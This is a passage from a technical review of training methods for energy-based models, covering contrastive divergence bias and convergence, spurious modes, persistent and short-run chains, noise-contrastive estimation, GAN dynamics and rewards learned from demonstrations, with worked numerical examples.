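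More sampler steps reduce the bias. Yuille showed this in *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences* (2004) by writing the average update as the likelihood gradient plus an error term. For a sampler that satisfies detailed balance, the error should shrink exponentially as the number of steps $k$ grows, at a rate set by the second-largest eigenvalue of the sampler's transition matrix. This eigenvalue is the largest fraction of a departure from the model's distribution that can remain after one step. If it is 0.1, each step leaves at most about a tenth of the error, but if it is 0.99, a hundred steps may still leave about a third.

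Training can itself slow the sampler down. For restricted Boltzmann machines, Fischer and Igel derived an upper bound on the bias of the CD-$k$ gradient. The bound depends on the number of variables, on $k$, on how far the chains' starting distribution is from the model's, and on the largest change in energy that altering a single variable can produce. Large weights allow large changes in energy, so the bound weakens as the weights grow. The actual bias plausibly grows too, since a sampler rarely makes moves that raise the energy a lot, but the bound doesn't prove this. Brügge, Fischer and Igel (2013), in *The flip-the-state transition operator for restricted Boltzmann machines*, address the problem with a transition rule that makes a change of state as likely as possible. They stress that the performance of contrastive divergence depends strongly on how well the Gibbs chain mixes, meaning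 how quickly its state stops depending on where it started.

### An update that is not a gradient

Gradient descent with small enough steps on a fixed loss lowers the loss at every step, so it cannot return to a parameter setting it has left. This argument does not apply to CD-1, because its update is not the gradient of any function, as Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) proved for restricted Boltzmann machines with binary variables in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*. They also constructed a regularisation function, an extra term in the training objective that depends only on the parameters, with which CD-1 cycles forever.

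Such a function can exist when the update is not a gradient. If the update is a gradient, adding up its push along a path through parameter space gives the change in some function's value from start to end, which is zero for any closed path. If the update is not a gradient, the sum is positive around some loop. Adding a regularisation function can redistribute the push along that loop and cancel any push away from it. The function's own contribution around the loop is zero, so the total stays positive, and the combined update can carry the parameters around the loop indefinitely.

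A regulariser built this way is very unlike those used in practice, which usually just keep the weights small. Sutskever and Tieleman call theirs counterintuitive. Their result rules out a proof that CD-1 converges under every regulariser, but it does not show that CD-1 cycles in ordinary training. CD-1 converged in all of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton's experiments, although they had no proof that it must.

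Sutskever and Tieleman also proved that the regularised update has a fixed point for a large class of regularisation functions. Their proof uses Brouwer's theorem, by which a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Weight decay, for example, shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. The average CD-1 update for a weight in such a machine lies between −1 and 1 because it is a difference between two frequencies. If weight decay subtracts 0.01 times the weight, it outweighs the CD-1 update whenever the weight's magnitude exceeds 100. With modest step sizes, weights between −100 and 100 therefore stay in that range, and Brouwer's theorem applies. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the fixed point, which may be unstable and sit inside a cycle.

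Contrastive divergence does follow a fixed objective in some cases. For Boltzmann machines without hidden units, the random-scan update follows the pseudo-likelihood. Whether an objective exists depends on both the model and the sampler.

### A game about the direction of time

Omer and Michaeli's *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) derives the update without dropping any term. In their account, contrastive divergence trains a discriminator to classify whether a Markov chain from the model runs forwards or backwards in time.

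Start a chain at a data point $x$ and let $y$ be its end point. Now show the discriminator the two points in random order and ask which came first. Write $K(x\to y)$ for the probability that the sampler moves from $x$ to $y$. If the sampler satisfies detailed balance, the log-odds that $x$ came first are

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)\,K(x\to y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)\,K(y\to x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

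When the model matches the data, both terms on the right are zero and the discriminator does no better than chance. Otherwise, the direction of the chain contains information about the model's errors. In the three-state example, a chain starts at A and ends at C with probability 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2, and starts at C and ends at A with probability 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.017. A chain between A and C is therefore twelve times as likely to have started at A as at C.

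To turn this into a training rule, keep the current parameters $\theta$ in the sampler and give the discriminator its own copy, $\theta'$. Replacing $p_{\text{data}}$ in the formula with $p_{\theta'}$ gives the discriminator's log-odds:

$$D=\bigl[E_\theta(x)-E_{\theta'}(x)\bigr]-\bigl[E_\theta(y)-E_{\theta'}(y)\bigr]$$

The normalising constants cancel. At the start $\theta'=\theta$, so $D$ is zero and the discriminator gives even odds. One gradient step on the standard binary classification loss then lowers the energy of $x$ and raises the energy of $y$ by equal amounts, which is exactly the contrastive divergence update. The next round begins by copying the new parameters into the sampler.

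The term that Hinton dropped never arises here, because the sampler stays fixed while the discriminator learns. The drawback is that the discriminator's task changes whenever the sampler does. *Energy Discrepancies* reports the same kind of changing loss, and Omer and Michaeli note that this agrees with the finding that no fixed objective produces the updates.

The game also explains how training can stop at a poor model. The discriminator can use only differences that the model's energies can express. In the two-unit machine with random scan and the 5% frequencies, training stops even though chains go from "both off" to "only the first on" nine times as often as they go back. An observer could easily tell the direction of those chains, but the discriminator cannot because the machine gives the two patterns the same energy at every weight.

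### Convergence theorems and their rates

Yuille gave conditions under which contrastive divergence converges to a chosen solution with probability 1. The learning rate must fall in inverse proportion to the number of updates, the energy gradient must be bounded, and the average update must point towards the solution strongly enough from every setting of the parameters. The last condition assumes much of what a convergence proof should establish, and Jiang and colleagues object that it fails even for a simple two-variable Gaussian model. They also object that Yuille did not clearly separate the effect of more updates from the effect of more data.

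Another early theorem applies to a modified algorithm rather than the usual one with random chains. In *Differential Contrastive Divergence*, McAllester (2009) makes the sampler's proposed moves infinitely small, which yields an update without random sampling. He proves that this version converges in general, and that it converges to the optimal parameters under assumptions he describes as natural but restrictive.

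Jiang and colleagues analysed the usual contrastive divergence algorithm for exponential families. In these models, the log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, apart from the normalising constant and a term that does not depend on the parameters. Boltzmann machines without hidden units are one example, so maximum likelihood has a single best solution to compare against. The theorem assumes that the data come from the model itself at some true parameter $\theta^*$. Training must keep the parameters in a bounded region by projecting them back if they leave it. Everywhere in that region, the sampler must approach the model's distribution at some minimum rate or faster. Further conditions limit how fast the model's distribution changes with the parameters and how often the features take extreme values.

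The proof divides training into two phases. Far from the maximum likelihood solution, the exact gradient is larger than the sampling error, so the parameters move quickly towards the solution. Close to the solution, the gradient is no longer larger than the error, and with a constant learning rate the parameters keep moving randomly around it. Their average over many updates still approaches $\theta^*$ as the number of training examples $n$ increases. The error of this average shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The theorem shows that some finite number of sampler steps is enough, but not that one step always is.

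The companion paper *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family* (Jiang, Wu and Wong, 2016) obtains the same rate when the learning rate decreases over time. Extra sampler steps change only the constant in front of the rate.

Maximum likelihood does better. Its error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) show in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* that contrastive divergence can also achieve this rate under certain regularity assumptions. Their bounds are non-asymptotic, meaning they apply to finite amounts of data and training, not only in the limit. Short chains therefore don't necessarily lead to the slower rate in the earlier theorems.

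Each of these rates measures the distance to a true parameter, which exists only if the data are realisable. For other data, a larger training set makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Even with unlimited half-and-half data, the two-unit machine trained by full sweeps comes to rest at 1.27 instead of 1.10.

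## Why do energy-based models keep modes that the data do not have?

In the two-unit machine, one full sweep can reach any of the four patterns, so CD-1 can produce any of them as a negative sample. Larger models contain regions that short chains from the data never reach. Training directly raises the energy only at the negative samples, so a low-energy region that no chain visits can keep its probability even if it contains no data. Such a region is a spurious mode, like the spurious memories that Hopfield and colleagues tried to remove by unlearning.

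### A mode that no chain reaches

In a four-state example, the states A, B, C and D lie on a line and have log-weights (negated energies) of 0, 0, −4 and 3. Half the data are at A and half at B. At each step, the sampler picks the left or right neighbour with equal probability, then moves or stays by the same rule as in the three-state example. If there is no neighbour on that side, it stays where it is.

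The exponentials of the log-weights are 1, 1, 0.018 and 20.1, so the model gives D a probability of 20.1/22.1, or 0.91. But D is two moves from B and three from A, so a one-step chain from the data cannot reach it. With a step size of 1, the updates are as follows:

| State | Data | Model | After 1 step from the data | Energy change, CD-1 | Energy change, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.455 |
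| B | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.495 | −0.005 | −0.455 |
| C | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| D | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.909 |

The exact gradient makes its largest correction at D, where CD-1 makes none. CD-1 also makes D harder to reach, because the few chains that step from B to C raise the energy of C, the barrier between B and D. D still loses some probability as the energies of A and B fall, but CD-1 takes about 150,000 updates to bring its probability below one half, compared with two for the exact gradient.

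Hinton's warning about slow samplers applies here, because the contrastive divergence is only 0.008 even though the KL divergence from the data to the model is 2.40. A slightly longer chain doesn't help much. The first CD-2 update raises D's energy by 0.002, and a chain started from the data takes about 440 steps on average to reach D.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so an update also changes the energy of inputs that no chain visited. This may remove a spurious mode by chance, but it can also create one, because lowering the energy of real images also lowers the energy of other inputs that the network processes similarly.

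### How persistent chains help and how they fail

Persistent chains can reach D because they don't return to the data after each update. If 100 such chains began at the data, one would reach D about every four or five updates at the starting energies. A chain at D steps back to C only about once in 2,200 steps, so it stays there while each update raises D's energy, until the energy is high enough for the chain to leave.

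With higher barriers, persistent chains get stuck too. Gao and colleagues note that they may have difficulty moving between the modes of an image model, so they sample from coarse to fine. They train separate models for images of 4 by 4, 16 by 16 and 64 by 64 pixels, and start each chain from a training image shrunk to a single pixel. After 30 Langevin steps at one size, they enlarge the result and start sampling from it at the next size. The coarse models should have fewer separate modes, so sampling can determine the overall layout before barriers between detailed images restrict the chains' movement.

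Even if there are chains in every mode, persistent training can give the modes the wrong probabilities. Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, analyse a model with two bell-shaped modes so far apart that chains don't cross between them. One parameter, $z$, sets the second mode's share of the probability, which is $e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})$. With small steps, persistent training changes it at approximately the rate

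$$\frac{dz}{dt}=q_{\text{chains}}-q_{\text{data}}$$

where $q_{\text{chains}}$ and $q_{\text{data}}$ are the shares of the chains and of the data in the second mode. The exact gradient would have the model's own share in place of $q_{\text{chains}}$. If half the chains and three quarters of the data are in the second mode, $z$ falls at a constant rate of 0.25. The model's share rises past the correct value of 0.75 and approaches 1, because no chain crosses over to change the count. Much later, the chains suddenly all move to one mode, the drift reverses, and the model collapses onto the other mode.

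If the chains start at the full data set, $q_{\text{chains}}$ equals $q_{\text{data}}$ and the rate is zero. The model then keeps whatever shares it started with, even though it could represent the data exactly. CD-$k$ has the same problem, because its chains start at the data and stay in the modes where they start.

### The Jarzynski correction

Carbone and colleagues correct the shares without requiring any chain to cross a barrier. They give each chain a weight $e^{A}$, which starts at 1. If an update raises the energy at the chain's position by some amount, $A$ falls by that amount. (The full formula also corrects for the finite size of the Langevin steps.) Training then uses a weighted average for the negative part of the gradient:

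$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(X)\,e^{A}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{A}\bigr]}$$

Here $X$ is the position of a chain. The formula follows from the Jarzynski equality, a 1997 result in physics that relates the normalising constants of two distributions, even if the process connecting them never reaches equilibrium. The formula therefore holds no matter how slowly the chains mix.

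In the four-state example, suppose the chains start in the model's own distribution, with 91% of them at D. The exact update raises D's energy by 0.909 and lowers A's and B's by 0.455 each. Each chain at D now has a weight of 0.40, and each chain at A or B has a weight of 1.58. No chain has moved, but D's weighted share is now 0.72, which is exactly its new probability under the model.

The equality assumes that the chains start as exact samples from the initial model, which is easy to arrange if that model is simple. It also applies to averages over infinitely many chains. A finite set can miss a mode altogether, and reweighting cannot recover a mode that contains no chains. The weights also grow uneven during training, until a few chains dominate the average. When this happens, the method resamples by copying chains with large weights, discarding those with small ones and resetting the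 weights.

Carbone and colleagues first tested their weighted method on a mixture of two modes in 50 dimensions, using 100,000 chains. The weighted method, persistent training and contrastive divergence all located both modes, but only the weighted method recovered the share of probability in each. Persistent training collapsed onto one mode, and contrastive divergence settled on the wrong shares. The test was deliberately hard for the unweighted methods, because the modes were too far apart for chains to cross between them.

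The next experiment used handwritten digits, with 5,600 images of the digit 2, 2,800 of 3 and 1,400 of 6. Persistent training generated all three digits but in the wrong proportions, while the weighted method came much closer. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) was 38.3 for persistent training, 36.4 when random changes to the images were added to help the chains mix, and 30.2 for the best weighted version. Weighting added about two hours to a 34-hour run. The CIFAR-10 scores indicate better images but don't measure whether the modes have the right proportions, which are unknown for natural photographs.

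### Short-run sampling

A different approach accepts that the chains never reach equilibrium. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, start every chain from random noise, run it for a fixed number of steps $K$ and use the end point as a negative sample. After training, they generate images with the same $K$ steps from noise and no longer treat the energy function as a description of the data. They call the short chain "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but its images can be realistic.

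Energy-based models keep modes that the data do not have because training, as in CD-$k$, stops once positives and negatives have the same average energy gradient. This constrains the truncated sampler's output, but not the distribution that the energy defines. When chains start from noise, even a perfect model is generally not a fixed point of training, because $K$ steps are too few to turn noise into samples from the model.

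A one-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the data have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The energy is $\theta x^2/2$, which defines a normal distribution with variance $1/\theta$, so the correct value of $\theta$ is 1. Each chain starts from noise with variance 100. A Langevin step subtracts $0.01\,\theta x$ from the current value $x$ and adds noise with variance 0.02. At $\theta=1$, the end points after ten steps still have variance 82, so training makes the energy steeper until their variance is 1:

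| Steps in training | $\theta$ where training rests | Variance of end points | Variance under the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.8 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

After ten-step training, samples have the right spread only if generation also stops at ten steps. Their variance is 9.8 after five steps, 1 after ten and 0.06 after twenty. The learned energy is much too narrow, but samples taken at ten steps don't show this.

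Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues found the same relation between chain length and steepness on CIFAR-10. The average slope of the energy along a chain was 7.78 for models trained with 5-step chains and 0.49 for those trained with 100-step chains. Image quality also improved with longer chains, as the Fréchet inception distance fell from 213 to 64.

When an image model's energy is too narrow, its lowest points are at pictures unlike any in the data. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, ran the samplers of earlier convolutional models far longer than in training. The samples, realistic at first, turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy than the real data. According to the paper, this happened with every previous model of this kind, including those whose chains started at data or at stored samples.

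Tuning the noise in the Langevin steps can avoid the defect. With too little noise, the sampler just moves downhill in energy. If it starts from random images, training can then adjust the slopes so that a chain reaches a realistic image in exactly the number of steps available. Doubling the number of steps halves the slopes, and the chains still never mix. With enough noise, the slopes must be steep enough to hold samples in place, so the equilibrium distribution itself matters. Using persistent chains and 500 steps per update, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues trained models whose long-run samples still looked realistic. Chains that started from noise needed about 20,000 steps per update to do the same.

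### Models that work at only one chain length

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found that much simpler models also depend on the chain length used in training. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines on handwritten digits, using chains that started from random states and ran for between 10 and 10,000 steps. After long training, each machine generated its best images when the sampler ran for about as many steps as it had in training, and the images got worse with longer runs. Eight other datasets, including photographs and human genomes, gave similar results.

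This dependence appears once the training chains are shorter than the mixing time, which grows as the model learns. Chains of 10 steps became too short after about 1,000 updates, chains of 500 steps after about 10,000, and chains of 10,000 steps after about 100,000.

Decelle and colleagues also compared three ways of starting a ten-step chain. After training, they ran each machine's sampler from random states for up to 100,000 steps:

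| Start of chains in training | Estimated likelihood of the data | Images from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| At the data (CD-10) | Quite high | No recognisable digits |
| At their last state (persistent) | Very high | Digits, but only after a very long run and with somewhat too many 0s |
| At random | Poor | Digits after 10 steps, but too many 1s in long runs |

CD-10 trains on chains that start at real images and run for only ten steps, so training never tests whether a chain started elsewhere would reach a digit. The usual explanation for its failure, which Decelle and colleagues cite, is that it creates separate low-energy regions around the data with high barriers between them. The high likelihood reported for CD-10 may also be too high, because it relies on a normalising constant estimated by sampling, and sampling that misses a low-energy region underestimates that constant.

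### Why training diverges

An update widens the energy gap between negatives and positives if the negatives already have higher energy, and narrows it otherwise. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues observed that the two kinds of update alternate in stable training. Widening the gap makes the energy slopes steeper, so the next chains move further downhill and end at lower energies, which reverses the gap.

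Training fails if updates keep widening the energy gap between data and samples, which makes the energy's slopes grow without limit, or keep narrowing it, which can flatten the energy until every image has the same value. Persistent chains with too little noise tend to cause flattening, because they move downhill from stored samples and easily reach energies below those of the data.

Practitioners use several remedies:

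- **Replay buffers.** These hold the stored states of persistent chains and occasionally replace one with fresh noise. Du and colleagues keep 10,000 images. They also change the colours of stored images, flip, rescale or blur them before sampling, which moves chains to related images that Langevin steps would struggle to reach.
- **Noise on the real images.** This spreads out the data distribution and makes it easier for short chains to match. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 for 5-step chains but only 0.03 for 100-step chains. Too much noise blurs the results. With 100 steps, raising it from 0.03 to 0.10 increased the Fréchet inception distance from 64 to 133.
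- **Limits on the energy function.** Besides spectral normalisation and Du and colleagues' extra loss, practitioners use a penalty on squared energies, which keeps the values from drifting.

These measures don't guarantee stability. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, replicated a method that trains one network as both an image classifier and an energy-based model. He used a replay buffer of 10,000 images, 40 sampler steps per update and noise on the data. All four of his runs, including two with a different sampler, were stable for more than 100 passes through CIFAR-10, then diverged suddenly between passes 115 and 132.

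In the two runs that recorded the collapse, the average energy of the negatives jumped from about −0.3 to between 37 and 38, while the real images' average rose by only about 1. The largest gradient rose from at most 32 in normal training to more than 75,000. This fits an explanation in the method's original paper that one stored image with unusually high energy produces a huge update. Knopov did not save the individual batches, so he could not confirm that such an image was the cause. The original paper reported that clipping gradients or energies and discarding unusual samples did not solve the problem.

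Before they diverged, Knopov's models also gave high probability to a kind of image that was not in their training data. At several checkpoints in both runs with the standard sampler, photographs of house numbers had lower average energy than CIFAR-10 images. Poor sampling may not be the only cause, because other deep generative models also assign higher likelihood to some images unlike their training data than to images like it.

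### Where the problem stands in 2026

Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, show that training against the model's own samples can now produce high-quality images at a much larger scale. Their largest model has 609 million parameters and generates 256-by-256-pixel images in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The model works on compressed images, which reduces the computation needed for sampling. Training combines a replay buffer, a penalty on squared energies and Du and colleagues' extra loss, and needs no spectral normalisation.

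The energy-based model reaches a Fréchet inception distance of 3.82. A diffusion-type model of similar size, which generates images by gradually removing noise, scores 5.9 under comparable conditions and 1.42 with guidance, a technique that steers samples more strongly towards their category. The energy-based model's quality comes only partly from better negatives. Lee and colleagues also train its internal features on real images to match those of an existing vision network, which cut the distance from 42.8 to 19.9 in a smaller version of the model.

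The results still depend on chain length. Training uses 40 sampler steps, and the distance is best at 60. Beyond that, individual images become sharper and more typical of their category, but the distance gets worse because the samples concentrate on fewer kinds of image. Lee and colleagues present this as a useful trade-off between quality and diversity. One would also expect it if the energy's own distribution is narrower than the data, as in the one-dimensional example. Only the state at step 40 goes into the buffer, so that the longer chains don't affect training.

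*Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) repeats the earlier conclusion that, for models trained with very short chains, long sampling does not lead to the data distribution. Kubo and Goto (2025), in *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation*, instead change the sampler, training Boltzmann machines with a fast parallel one. Its output follows the model at an unknown temperature, which in effect multiplies all the energies by an unknown factor, so they estimate the temperature during training and adjust the model to match. On synthetic data from spin glasses, which are physical systems with many separate low-energy states, their method outperformed conventional Boltzmann machine training.

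## What happens when a classifier or reward model separates the data from the model's samples?

Energy-based models need slow samplers to produce their negatives. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, instead draws them from a noise distribution that is easy to sample and has a known density. The trainer fits a classifier to separate the data from the noise, then derives the data's density from the classifier's output.

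### Reading a density off a classifier

Suppose half the classifier's examples are real and half are noise. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, writes the classifier's probability that $x$ is real as

$$D(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+q(x)}$$

where $q$ is the noise density and $p_\theta$ is the model. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, which means maximising

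$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

By Bayes' theorem, the best classifier outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+q(x))$, and $D$ equals this only when $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$. The data density at a point is therefore the best classifier's odds times the noise density. For example, suppose the states A, B and C each have probability 1/3 under the noise, and probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the data. The best classifier gives A a probability of 0.643 of being real, which is odds of 1.8. Multiplying 1.8 by the noise probability of 1/3 gives 0.6, the probability of A under the data.

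The method also avoids computing the normalising constant. If the model's values are too high everywhere, the classifier misclassifies noise as data, so the constant can be learned as another parameter. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) cites a theorem by Gutmann and Hyvärinen that the optimal model is normalised.

Choosing the noise is difficult. A classifier can tell photographs from random pixels without learning much about photographs, and Goodfellow notes that models trained against such simple noise often fit the data badly. A common rule is to make the noise as similar to the data as possible, although *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) questions whether this gives the most accurate estimates. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model to the data and using it as the noise.

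### Copying the model into the noise

Goodfellow took their suggestion to its limit by copying the model into the noise distribution before every update. The copy stays fixed during the update, so only $p_\theta$ has a gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[(1-D)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\bigl[D\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

With a fresh copy, $q=p_\theta$ and $D$ is one half everywhere. The second average then runs over the model's own samples, and for a normalised model it is zero. What remains is

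$$\nabla_\theta V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

which is half the likelihood gradient.

For an autoregressive language model, this procedure is supervised fine-tuning at half the learning rate, plus some sampling noise. For an energy-based model, the classifier's log-odds are the old energy minus the new one, and the update is half the usual likelihood gradient, including both the data term and the term from the model's samples.

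The value of $V$ cannot show whether training is making progress. Each copy makes the noise identical to the model, so every update starts at $-2\log 2$, or about −1.39.

The identity also holds only at the moment the model is copied. As the model diverges from its copy, $D$ moves away from one half, so examples whose probability has risen count less as positives and more as negatives. If the copy stays frozen until training finishes, the procedure is ordinary noise-contrastive estimation with an older model as the noise. The optimum is still the data distribution if the model can represent it. Otherwise, the result of training depends on how old the copy is.

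### A separate classifier

A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses the same function $V$ but trains two networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator is a classifier with its own parameters. The discriminator's updates raise $V$ and the generator's updates lower it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that noise-contrastive estimation learns a density inside the classifier, whereas a GAN learns a sampler. *f-GAN* (2016) describes noise-contrastive estimation as a GAN whose generator never changes.

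If both networks could represent any function, the only equilibrium would be a generator that reproduces the data distribution and a discriminator that assigns every sample a probability of 1/2 of being real. But the generator doesn't follow the likelihood gradient during training. Goodfellow shows that this would require a reward of $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$ for each sample $x$, where $p_g$ is the generator's distribution. With an ideal discriminator, the GAN's reward is the logarithm of one plus this ratio. In the three-state model, which gives A and C probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the GAN's rewards for A and C are 1.22 and 0.18, while the likelihood gradient would require 2.4 and 0.2. The likelihood reward is impractical because an untrained generator hardly ever produces a sample with a high ratio, so the few it does produce dominate the gradient estimate.

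Maximum likelihood and noise-contrastive estimation each maximise one function, but a GAN's equilibrium, where the generator's samples match the data, is a saddle point, a maximum for the discriminator and a minimum for the generator. Goodfellow warned in 2014 that training might oscillate around this point, though he had no evidence that it did.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) supplied an example in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* In their Dirac-GAN, every real example is the number 0. The generator has one parameter $\theta$ and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator also has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives the input $x$ log-odds of $\psi x$ of being a generated sample. With infinitely small steps, *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (2021) gives the motion as

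$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

where $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$, whose slope $f'$ is always positive. Both rates are zero only at $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator matches the data.

Training never gets there, because the parameters move in a circle. Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$, then adding them, gives zero, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant. Starting from $\theta=1$ and $\psi=0$, the discriminator learns to label positive numbers as generated, and $\psi$ rises. This pushes $\theta$ down to 0, but by then $\psi$ has reached its maximum of 1, so $\theta$ overshoots into negative numbers. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

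If both networks update at the same time, finite steps turn the circling into an outward spiral. With a step size of 0.1, each circle near the equilibrium takes about 126 updates and is about 17% wider than the one before. When Mescheder and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, training settled into stable cycles.

A penalty on the discriminator's slope at the real data fixes the problem. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty subtracts $\gamma\psi$ from the rate of change of $\psi$. With $\gamma=0.2$, each turn around the equilibrium is just over a quarter as wide as the previous one. Mescheder and colleagues prove that such penalties also give local convergence in more general GANs. Adding noise to the inputs works too. Wasserstein GANs, which use a different loss, don't converge on the Dirac-GAN example if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update.

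The example depends on the data occupying a thin slice of the input space, here a single point. Earlier work proved that GANs converge on smoother data distributions when training starts near the equilibrium and takes small steps. Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images are closer to a thin slice than to a smooth distribution.

Self-contrastive training avoids these circles because its classifier is defined entirely by the model and its copy, with no parameters of its own. Making a fresh copy therefore immediately resets the classifier to even odds. A separate discriminator keeps its old slope until further updates change it. Comparing real and generated examples in pairs doesn't remove this lag. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that a paired loss produces the same circular motion in the Dirac-GAN.

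### Turning the classifier into a reward

Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations to train an agent to behave like an expert. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the policy as the generator. A classifier learns to separate the expert's situation–action pairs from the policy's. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy with the classifier's output as the reward, raising the probability of actions that earn a high reward.

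For the best classifier, *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the measure of mismatch that the policy has to reduce as

$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. Up to a constant, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their average. Ho and Ermon also add a bonus for random behaviour, with an adjustable weight. The method therefore aims to reproduce what the expert does, and it contains no separate measure of whether the expert does well.

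In 2016 Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine showed that a GAN with a suitably structured classifier is equivalent to learning a reward by maximum likelihood. Let the reward $r(y)$ for a behaviour $y$ define an energy-based model, $p_r(y)=e^{r(y)}/Z$, and let the classifier be $D=p_r/(p_r+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy's known distribution. If the policy minimises $\log(1-D)-\log D$ over its own samples, its average cost is

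$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\log\pi(y)-r(y)\bigr]+\log Z=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_r)$$

The policy thus learns to sample from $p_r$, whereas other energy-based models use a Markov chain for this. Once the policy samples from $p_r$, Goodfellow's identity applies, so the classifier's update to $r$ is half the likelihood gradient.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the same gradient for a language model that must also stay close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the restraint, and the likelihood gradient for the reward is

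$$\frac1\beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\nabla r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla r]\Bigr)$$

A reward can also be learned from comparisons. In the usual model, called Bradley–Terry, $y$ is preferred to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. People normally supply the preferences. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games, also automatically labelled demonstrations as preferred to the agent's own behaviour, so those labels record only who produced the behaviour.

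### What remains of the reward at the match

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out the reward that such labels produce. Take two responses $i$ and $j$. The demonstrator gives $i$ and the policy gives $j$ with probability $p_{\text{data}}(i)\,\pi(j)$, and the roles are reversed with probability $p_{\text{data}}(j)\,\pi(i)$. The loss for this pair is lowest when the reward difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. All the pairs agree on a single solution:

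$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi(y)}+c$$

The constant $c$ is arbitrary because only differences in reward affect a comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rewards learned from human preferences and notes that fixing the reward of one reference action determines the constant.

With data probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $c=0$, the best reward changes with the policy as follows:

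| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | +0.88 | +0.18 | −1.61 |
| 0.37, 0.28, 0.35 | +0.48 | +0.07 | −1.25 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (match) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
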